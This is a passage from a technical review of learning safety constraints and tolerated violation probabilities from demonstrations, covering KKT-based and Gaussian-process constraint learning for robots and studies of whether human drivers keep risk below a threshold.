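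The demonstrators in Chou and colleagues' work move deterministically and obey hard constraints. Chou and colleagues use the KKT conditions to work backward from the demonstrations, as Li and colleagues do for the power grid. A demonstration has to be locally optimal, so if a path bends where the known costs and constraints don't explain it, an unknown constraint must be causing the bend. A path around an obstacle may reveal the obstacle's left, right and bottom edges but not its top.

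The method describes the unsafe set as a union of boxes with unknown positions and sizes. It finds the largest block of parameter values for which the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions, removes that block, and repeats until no such values remain. Chou and colleagues prove that for boxes this finds every consistent value in a finite number of rounds. The belief is the prior restricted to these values and rescaled to sum to 1.

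The planner can keep the probability of a violation within a fixed limit ε, find the plan with the smallest ε, or minimize the ratio of cost to the probability of safety. When the robot touches or senses an obstacle, it removes the constraints that contradict the measurement and plans again.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) carries a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of partly unknown size. The weight acts as an unknown limit on the squared control effort. A single demonstration shows that values up to 97.85 are safe, and the observer knows in advance that the limit is at most 100. The drone has too little time to satisfy every possible constraint, so its first plan is to fly over all possible obstacles, at the risk of exceeding the control limit.

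| Planner | Average number of violations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief over all consistent constraints | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Enforces as many sampled constraints as it can | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Avoids only what is certainly unsafe | 9.10 | 4.65 |

The first plan satisfies 69.1% of the possible constraints, so it has a 30.9% chance of a violation. After each violation, the drone switches to the next contingency plan. These plans satisfy 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0% of the constraints still possible at that point. The percentages imply an average of 0.53 violations, close to the 0.54 in the table. The predicted distribution closely matched 500,000 simulated trials.

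The trials drew the true constraint from the same uniform belief that the planner used, so they test the risk calculation but not whether the belief is realistic. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior that gives more weight to large obstacles, which produced more cautious paths from the same demonstration.

Two other tests measured the total movement of a simulated arm with seven joints. In the first, the arm had to move around a shelf after two demonstrations, and its first plan hit a box that was not in the model. No single box was consistent with both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method added a second box and found a new path. The arm moved 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 for a planner without the demonstrations and 143.31 for one that kept treating untried paths as clear. In the second test, which used imperfect demonstrations from a person in virtual reality,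 the arm moved 7.78 radians.

In the other test, a quadrotor flew through a maze with five partly known obstacles. Its average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that avoided every possible obstacle and 5.51 for an optimistic one that often explored a dead end. Extra constraints ensured that it could always brake before a collision, so uncertainty about the obstacles affected its efficiency rather than its safety.

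### Gaussian-process constraints

Boxes describe some obstacles badly, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of boxes. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) replaces the boxes with a smooth function g that is negative in safe states, positive in unsafe ones and zero on the boundary.

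The observer first looks for moments when the demonstrator touches the boundary. At each time step, it sets the multiplier of the unknown constraint to zero and checks whether the remaining KKT conditions can still hold. If they cannot, the constraint must be binding there, so g = 0. This check can miss contacts where the demonstrator would have taken the same path without the constraint, as a robot driving straight along a flat wall might.

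The observer uses the KKT conditions again to determine the direction in which g increases at the contacts it finds. It keeps only the points where this direction is unique. It then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to both the zeros and the directions. The Gaussian process gives every state a mean value of g and a standard deviation, which is larger far from the contacts.

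Chou and colleagues tested the method on five simulated problems. The table shows the percentage of states the observer misclassifies when it uses the mean of g, and when it adds two standard deviations to the mean as a precaution.

| Problem | Demonstrations | Wrongly safe, mean | Wrongly unsafe, mean | Wrongly safe, cautious | Wrongly unsafe, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, hollow cup | 4 | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0% | 3.5% |
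| Car, hills above a height limit | 9 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.07% | 64.8% |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 24 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Quadrotor, tree | 25 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.004% | 31.4% |
| Three-jointed arm | 50 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 70.6% |

An older method based on boxes wrongly marked 6% to 23% of states as safe in four of the problems. It made no errors on the two-box problem, where it was given the number and type of obstacles. The cautious Gaussian-process boundary almost eliminated dangerous errors, but in three of the five problems it also marked most of the safe or unexplored map as unsafe.

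The planner grows a tree of possible paths from the start without using this fixed boundary. It keeps a new point only if the whole path leading to it is safe with a joint probability of at least 90%. The values of g along a path have a joint Gaussian distribution, so the planner can calculate this probability without Boole's inequality.

Chou and colleagues show five plans for the car and six for the quadrotor near the tree, and none violated the true constraint. Eleven plans are too few to confirm the 90%. Even if each had an independent 20% risk, all eleven would be safe about 9% of the time. The plans are also not independent, since those for the same problem rely on the same learned function. The 90% describes how often a plan would be safe over many constraints drawn from the Gaussian process, and this comparison includes only two true constraints.

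In both planners, the designer sets the probability limit, or asks for the lowest one possible, and applies it to the observer's uncertainty. Suppose a dock robot has no stopping error, and the observer assigns 95% probability to the edge being at 10 m and 5% to it being at 9.5 m. The robot may drive to 9.9 m if ε = 5% but has to stop at 9.5 m if ε = 1%, even though the demonstrator is the same in both cases. If the edge is at 9.5 m, a robot that drives to 9.9 m rolls off on every run, whereas a demonstrator with δ = 5% knows where the edge is and accepts a risk of up to 5% on each run.

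### Noise in the demonstrations

Both planners assume noise-free demonstrations. The KKT conditions are sensitive to this assumption because a constraint can have a positive multiplier only if it holds with exact equality. If a driver steers at a limit of 0.35 and the sensor records 0.34, the observer will treat the constraint as slack and look for another reason the driver did not steer faster.

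*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) addresses this problem for recordings that have Gaussian errors of known variance, while the robot's actual motion is deterministic. It lets a constraint count as partly binding instead of classifying each one as binding or slack. A constraint whose average recorded value is at the limit counts as 50% binding, and one whose average is a standard deviation inside the limit counts as 16% binding. These percentages describe measurement error and are unrelated to δ.

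In the tests, the observer knows the constraints and infers the weights in the objective. The table gives the average error in these weights when the noise is 5% of the mean input, with ten demonstrations per experiment. The simple fix treats recordings beyond the limit as if they were at the limit.

| Simulated system | Standard method | Simple fix | Partly binding constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
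| Mass on a spring | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Inverted pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Bicycle model of a car | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

For the bicycle model, the true weights lie between 3 and 10, so the standard method's estimates are useless. Rickenbach and colleagues do not recover constraints, but the mistake they correct would also affect an observer inferring δ. On the dock, an observer who wrongly concluded the constraint was slack would infer only a lower limit on δ and attribute the rest of the robot's caution to its objective.

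In *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025) infer constraints from demonstrators whose motion is noisy. The demonstrator plans a nominal trajectory and corrects deviations from it using measurements that may be incomplete or noisy. The noise stays within known bounds, and the demonstrator's plan satisfies the constraint even in the worst case, so the tolerated violation probability δ is zero.

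The observer needs many recordings of the same plan, at least 43 if it sees two position coordinates over 20 steps. It works out how the demonstrator responds to deviations from the differences between the recordings, then reconstructs the nominal trajectory and applies the KKT conditions to the worst-case planning problem. Chiu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the response and the nominal trajectory exactly when the dynamics are linear and the recordings arrive without errors. With transmission errors, the errors in both estimates grow at most in proportion to the transmission errors.

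The simulations used 100 recordings each and covered four kinds of vehicle model and three kinds of controller. Without transmission errors, the method recovered the obstacles accurately in every case, while an earlier method for noise-free demonstrations put the boundary in the wrong place. In the dock example, a demonstrator who plans for the worst case aims at 9.4 m if stopping errors never exceed 0.6 m. A noise-free method would put the edge there, but an observer who knows the bound can add the 0.6 m and find the edge at 10 m.

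This correction is wrong if the demonstrator accepts some risk. With δ = 5%, the same robot aims at about 9.67 m, and the observer would put the edge at 10.27 m. A planner that copied the worst-case rule would still aim at 9.67 m under the same noise. But if better brakes halved the errors, it would drive to its target of 9.9 m, where the risk of rolling off is about 16%.

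## Human data: whether people keep risk below a threshold

Inferring a tolerated violation probability δ from human behaviour makes sense only if people have one. A person might instead weigh danger against reward each time, accepting more risk when there is more to gain. Researchers have fitted both threshold and trade-off models to drivers' behaviour, mostly in simulators.

### The Driver's Risk Field

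Näätänen and Summala (1976) proposed that drivers accept any position on the road as long as the risk they perceive stays below a personal threshold, and correct their position only when the risk exceeds that threshold. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) turned this theory into a working model in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*.

Its main component, the Driver's Risk Field, is a map of the road ahead. It represents how likely the driver thinks the car is to be at each point in the next few seconds. The field follows the path the car would take at its current steering angle. With the fitted values, its height at a distance of s metres along that path, at a speed of v metres per second, is

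$$F(s) = 0.0064\,(3.5\,v - s)^2,$$

which falls to zero at the distance the car covers in 3.5 seconds. Across the path, the field has a Gaussian profile. Its outer side widens as the driver steers more sharply, because larger steering movements are less precise. This asymmetry makes the model cut corners, as people do.

The model multiplies the field at each point i of a grid by the cost c of being there and adds up the results:

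$$C = \sum_i F_i\, c_i.$$

The driver's own lane has a cost of 0, the area outside the lane boundary 500 and another car 2,500. When C is below the threshold, the controller accelerates towards a desired speed. When C is above it, the controller searches for a steering angle that lowers C to the threshold, and brakes if there is none.

The threshold therefore applies to probability times consequence. Even if F were a true probability, this rule would limit expected cost at each moment, which is not a chance constraint. With a threshold of 25, for example, a driver would accept a 5% probability of leaving the lane but only a 1% probability of hitting a car. The two rules are equivalent if there is only one kind of hazard, in which case δ is the threshold divided by the hazard's cost.

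But F is not a true probability, because its height at the car is about 31 at 20 m/s and a probability cannot exceed 1. C is also a sum over grid points, so halving the grid spacing would roughly quadruple it even if the driving stayed the same.

### One volunteer and seven scenarios

To find realistic parameter values, Kolekar and colleagues asked a 25-year-old man to drive a track in a simulator as he normally would for ten runs and faster for another ten. They fitted the model to one section of the track. The model's speed and position in the lane then mostly stayed within two standard deviations of his.

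They then simulated the model in seven scenarios and compared the results with published studies of other drivers. The model reproduced the main trends in the table.

| Scenario | What drivers do |
|---|---|
| Curves | Cut tight curves more, and take wide curves faster |
| Lane width | Drive faster and wander more in wide lanes |
| Cars parked partly on the road | Move away from them and slow down |
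| Hazards beside the road | Move away from a hazard on one side, slow down for hazards on both |
| Following a car | Keep about the same time gap at different speeds |
| Overtaking | Cover more distance when the other car is faster |
| Oncoming traffic | Move away from it |

The comparison covers the direction of each effect but not its size. When following a car, the model kept a longer time gap than the average driver. After overtaking, it did not return fully to its own lane, because the model assigns almost no penalty to being in the overtaking lane. It also slowed down for oncoming cars. One study of real drivers found significant slowing, but another did not.

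These results are stronger evidence for the risk field than for the claim that drivers keep risk below a threshold. A driver who weighed risk against speed without using a threshold would also slow down for tight curves and move away from parked cars. Kolekar and colleagues did not compare their controller with one that makes this trade-off.

### Thresholds measured in seconds

*A risk-based driver behaviour model* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver as a model-predictive controller that replans every 0.1 seconds and looks 5 seconds ahead. Each driver has personal thresholds for time headway (roughly the time the car needs to cover the gap to the car in front) and time to line crossing (the time left before the car would cross a lane boundary on its present heading).

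Yuan and colleagues fitted the thresholds to part of the simulator recordings from two drivers. Each driver followed a car for 9 seconds and then changed lanes, ten times in all. The headway threshold was 1.6 seconds for both drivers. The line-crossing threshold was 1.6 seconds for the first driver and 2.4 seconds for the second, who turned less sharply when changing lanes.

In plots, the model's paths and speeds resemble those of the drivers, but Yuan and colleagues do not report the size of the errors or test any other model. They also chose the desired speeds to match the recordings and set the start of the lane change by hand. The test therefore shows that two thresholds can describe some of the difference between two drivers, but it does not show that the drivers have thresholds.

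The thresholds are also soft limits. If the time to line crossing t falls below its threshold ζ, the model adds a penalty proportional to (ζ − t)² and weighs it against comfort and speed. A fitted threshold therefore depends on the weight of the penalty, which Yuan and colleagues set by hand at 0.7. If a driver gains 0.28 units for each second of margin given up, the driver does best 0.2 seconds below the threshold, so a driver who keeps 1.4 seconds seems to have a threshold of 1.6 seconds. With a weight of 0.35, that threshold would seem to be 1.8 seconds.

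### Risk bands in recorded traffic

In *Learning Risk Level Set Parameters from Data Sets for Safer Driving*, Pierson, Schwarting and colleagues use two sets of real traffic recordings. HighD covers over 100,000 vehicles on motorways, and NGSIM covers two city streets and two highways in the United States. They give each vehicle a congestion cost H at each moment, which sums the contributions of the surrounding vehicles according to their position and motion.

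They call the risk low when H is below 1, medium from 1 to 5, and high above 5, cutoffs they chose by looking at the data. The medium band contains most vehicles in ordinary manoeuvres, while values above 5 typically came from tailgating, sudden swerves and similar behaviour. In HighD, the average distance to the nearest vehicle fell from 17.7 m in the low band to 7.4 m in the high band. Average speed also fell, from 28 to 20 m/s, partly because the high band includes stop-and-go traffic.

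These bands classify traffic situations, and drivers may not treat 5 as a limit. In one HighD recording, a car came up behind a line of stopped vehicles, braked hard and waited for a truck to pass before changing lanes. Its H rose well above 5, but the driver may not have chosen that level of risk. To infer a driver's personal limit, an observer would have to know what other options the driver had and which of them the driver refused. H is also not a collision probability, because the method does not relate it to how often collisions happen.

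Pierson and colleagues also simulated cars that plan with limits of 1, 3, 5 and 8 on H, running 100 trials for each limit at each of six traffic densities. Cars with higher limits generally changed lanes more often and travelled farther in two minutes. But with only 10 other cars on the road, performance was the same for all four limits. The constraint was not binding at that density, so even perfect observations of a car's driving would not have revealed which of the four limits it used.

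### Drivers without a cut-off

Other models have no threshold. Jensen, Luster and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, assume that a driver imagines where each action would lead after a short preview time, then chooses among them according to the Boltzmann choice model. The probability of an action falls smoothly as the risk of the resulting state and the effort of steering, braking or accelerating increase. The risk of a state rises with distance from the centre of the lane, closeness to an obstacle and deviation from the target speed.

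In the experiment, researchers in Colorado and at Purdue University ran 19 trials with six student drivers. The students drove a simulated 4.8 km road at night, using only their non-dominant hand, and had to avoid four tyres while keeping to 45 mph. Jensen and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of the 76 encounters with a tyre. The weight on avoiding the tyre had a median of 16, but its 5th and 95th percentiles were 0 and 111.

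This spread may reflect attitudes to risk only weakly, because the fitted field is very narrow. If an action would take the car to 1 m from the tyre, the obstacle adds less than 0.002 to the risk, even with a weight of 111. The weight matters only for actions that bring the car closer, which a careful driver has little reason to choose.

To test the model's predictions, Jensen and colleagues fitted it to the first two tyres of a trial and simulated the drive past the other two. The predicted position stayed within 3 m of the driver's path for up to 20 seconds, with a median error of 0.8 m at 20 seconds. This measure ignores timing, so a predicted car far ahead of the real one would still score well if it was on the same path. The predicted speed was off by an average of 2.5 m/s at 20 seconds. They excluded the two trials in which the driver hit a tyre, although such trials are especially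 relevant to accepted risk.

### Weighing bad outcomes by degree

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, also do without a cut-off, but let people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. They model a person as minimizing

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z],$$

where Z is the uncertain cost and 𝒫 is a set of probability distributions over what might happen. The person judges each option by its average cost under the least favourable distribution in the set. If 𝒫 contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every distribution, the person considers only the worst case. The conditional value-at-risk is one of the many rules in between.

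Majumdar and colleagues had ten participants play a driving game with a joystick. Participants had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as possible, and a bar on the screen showed a score for closeness. The researchers warned them of "significant penalties" for passing the lead car. Every two seconds the lead car began one of five manoeuvres, chosen at random, and a timer counted down to the next one. The most dangerous manoeuvre, slowing by 7.5 m/s, had a probability of 2.5%. After two minutes of familiarization and one minute of practice, each participant played for two more minutes. The researchers fitted the model to data from the first of these minutes and tested its predictions on the second.

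Some participants dropped back just before each manoeuvre and closed the gap afterwards, while others stayed close throughout. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants. The improvement was about 30% in the best case, but 5% or less for three of the eight. For participant 9, the risk-sensitive model's error was about twice as large as the risk-neutral model's, at 11.6 compared with 5.6. Largely because of this participant, the average errors over all ten are close, at 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one. Without participant 9, they are 5.21 and 6.00.

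The algorithm starts with every distribution in 𝒫 and removes those that conflict with the person's choices. If the choices rule out little of 𝒫, the model predicts a driver who always prepares for the worst. This probably explains the failure for participant 9, for whom almost all of 𝒫 remained. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that more training data might have helped.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) had ten participants use a more realistic simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. They report that the risk-sensitive model again predicted behaviour better than the risk-neutral one, especially where a collision was possible. They also prove that, for single decisions with a known and strictly convex cost, the algorithm can predict a person's actions exactly if it has enough demonstrations. It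 may still find the wrong set 𝒫, because different sets can lead to the same actions.

Both studies are evidence against risk neutrality, but they don't count against a threshold because neither compares the risk-sensitive model with one that has a threshold. A driver with a fixed limit on collision probability would also drop back before each manoeuvre.

### Varying the reward

An experiment could separate the two accounts by changing only the reward for taking risk. The risk a person accepts should rise with the reward if they weigh one against the other, but stay the same if they have a binding threshold.

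The loading dock can serve as a model for the experiment, with the same target, edge and stopping error of 0.2 m. Participants lose points for each centimetre short of the target and a fixed number of points for going over the edge. Suppose everyone starts at a risk of 5%. The table shows the risk that each rule predicts after one change.

| Rule | Twice the reward for getting closer | Twice the penalty for going over |
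|---|---|---|
| Limit on probability | 5% | 5% |
| Limit on probability times consequence | 5% | 2.5% |
| Highest average score, with no limit | 12.5% | 2.2% |

A person's response to the reward distinguishes both kinds of limit from a trade-off, and their response to the penalty then distinguishes a chance constraint from a threshold like that of Kolekar and colleagues. A risk-sensitive person would give the edge more weight than maximizing the average score requires, but would generally still respond to the reward.

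The experimenters should compare stopping positions rather than count falls, because falls are rare. In the third row of the table, doubling the reward moves the aim by 10 cm. Detecting that shift with 80% power takes about 64 stops at each reward level, compared with about 220 if the experimenters only count falls. For a participant who starts at a risk of 0.1%, it takes about 290 stops at each level using stopping positions and about 19,000 using falls.

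The hazard must also have many levels of risk. In Majumdar and colleagues' game, the leader either slows down or does not, so a participant who weighs risk against reward might keep the same distance over a range of rewards and then suddenly move closer. Over that range, the participant would look like someone who keeps risk below a threshold.

Two reward levels would not be enough, because a person with a limit may still accept less risk than it allows. Suppose a participant weighs risk against reward but never accepts a risk above 10%. The accepted risk would rise from 2.2% at half the original reward to 5% at the original reward, then stay at 10% when the reward doubled or tripled. Without a limit, it would reach 24% at the triple reward. This plateau would be good evidence for a threshold, provided participants still responded to the reward in other ways. Otherwise, they may have stopped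 paying attention to it.

Of these driving studies, the one by Kolekar and colleagues comes closest to such a test. When they told their volunteer to drive faster, his fitted threshold rose by 73%, from 3,000 to 5,200. Taken at face value, this is evidence against a fixed threshold, but it comes from only one driver, and he may have taken the instruction as a request to accept more risk rather than as a better reason to accept it. Kolekar and colleagues also assumed that his risk field was the same in both conditions, so any change in his driving had to show up in the other fitted parameters, mainly the threshold and the desired speed.

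The higher threshold may also follow from his higher speed. On a straight road, the total of the field grows with roughly the cube of the speed, so the rise in his fitted desired speed from 21.6 to 26.0 m/s would increase it by 74%. The new threshold is therefore about what is required for him to drive that fast in the model.

### From a fitted threshold to a collision probability

A threshold that passed the reward test would still have to be converted into a probability. For the time-headway model, this requires the distribution of the driver's reaction times and the frequency of emergencies. If the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind brakes equally hard after reacting, the cars collide when the reaction time exceeds the headway. If reaction times are Gaussian with a mean of 1.0 second and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, a headway of 1.6 seconds gives a collision probability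 of 2.3% per emergency. With a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the probability is 0.13%. Two drivers with the same fitted headway of 1.6 seconds, like those of Yuan and colleagues, could therefore run very different risks.

The probability of a collision per trip also depends on how often the car in front brakes so hard. If this happens once in 1,000 trips, a 2.3% chance of collision per emergency means 23 collisions per million trips. An observer has to decide which of these numbers to treat as the violation probability.

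For the Driver's Risk Field, the observer would first have to replace F with measured probabilities of where the car will be, and replace the assumed costs with costs whose meaning is known. Behaviour alone cannot determine this scale, just as it cannot determine the scale of a learned budget.

These steps would give the risk the driver actually takes. If the driver misjudges the noise, this differs from the intended risk, as in the loading dock example.

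Such errors can easily arise in the driving game, because Majumdar and colleagues did not tell participants the probabilities of the manoeuvres, and a minute of practice has a 47% chance of containing no sudden slowing. A participant who dropped back a long way may have been averse to risk or thought that the leader slowed down more often than it did. One cautious participant dropped back even farther than the risk-sensitive model predicted. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this participant may have overestimated how much the leader would slow.

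Experimenters could measure these beliefs separately. Before each stop on the dock, for example, they could offer participants a choice between winning a prize if they stop short of the edge and winning the same prize with a stated probability. The probability at which a participant switches gives their estimate of their chance of success. To keep the bet from changing where participants aim, the experimenters could paint a line for them to aim at and vary its distance from the edge.
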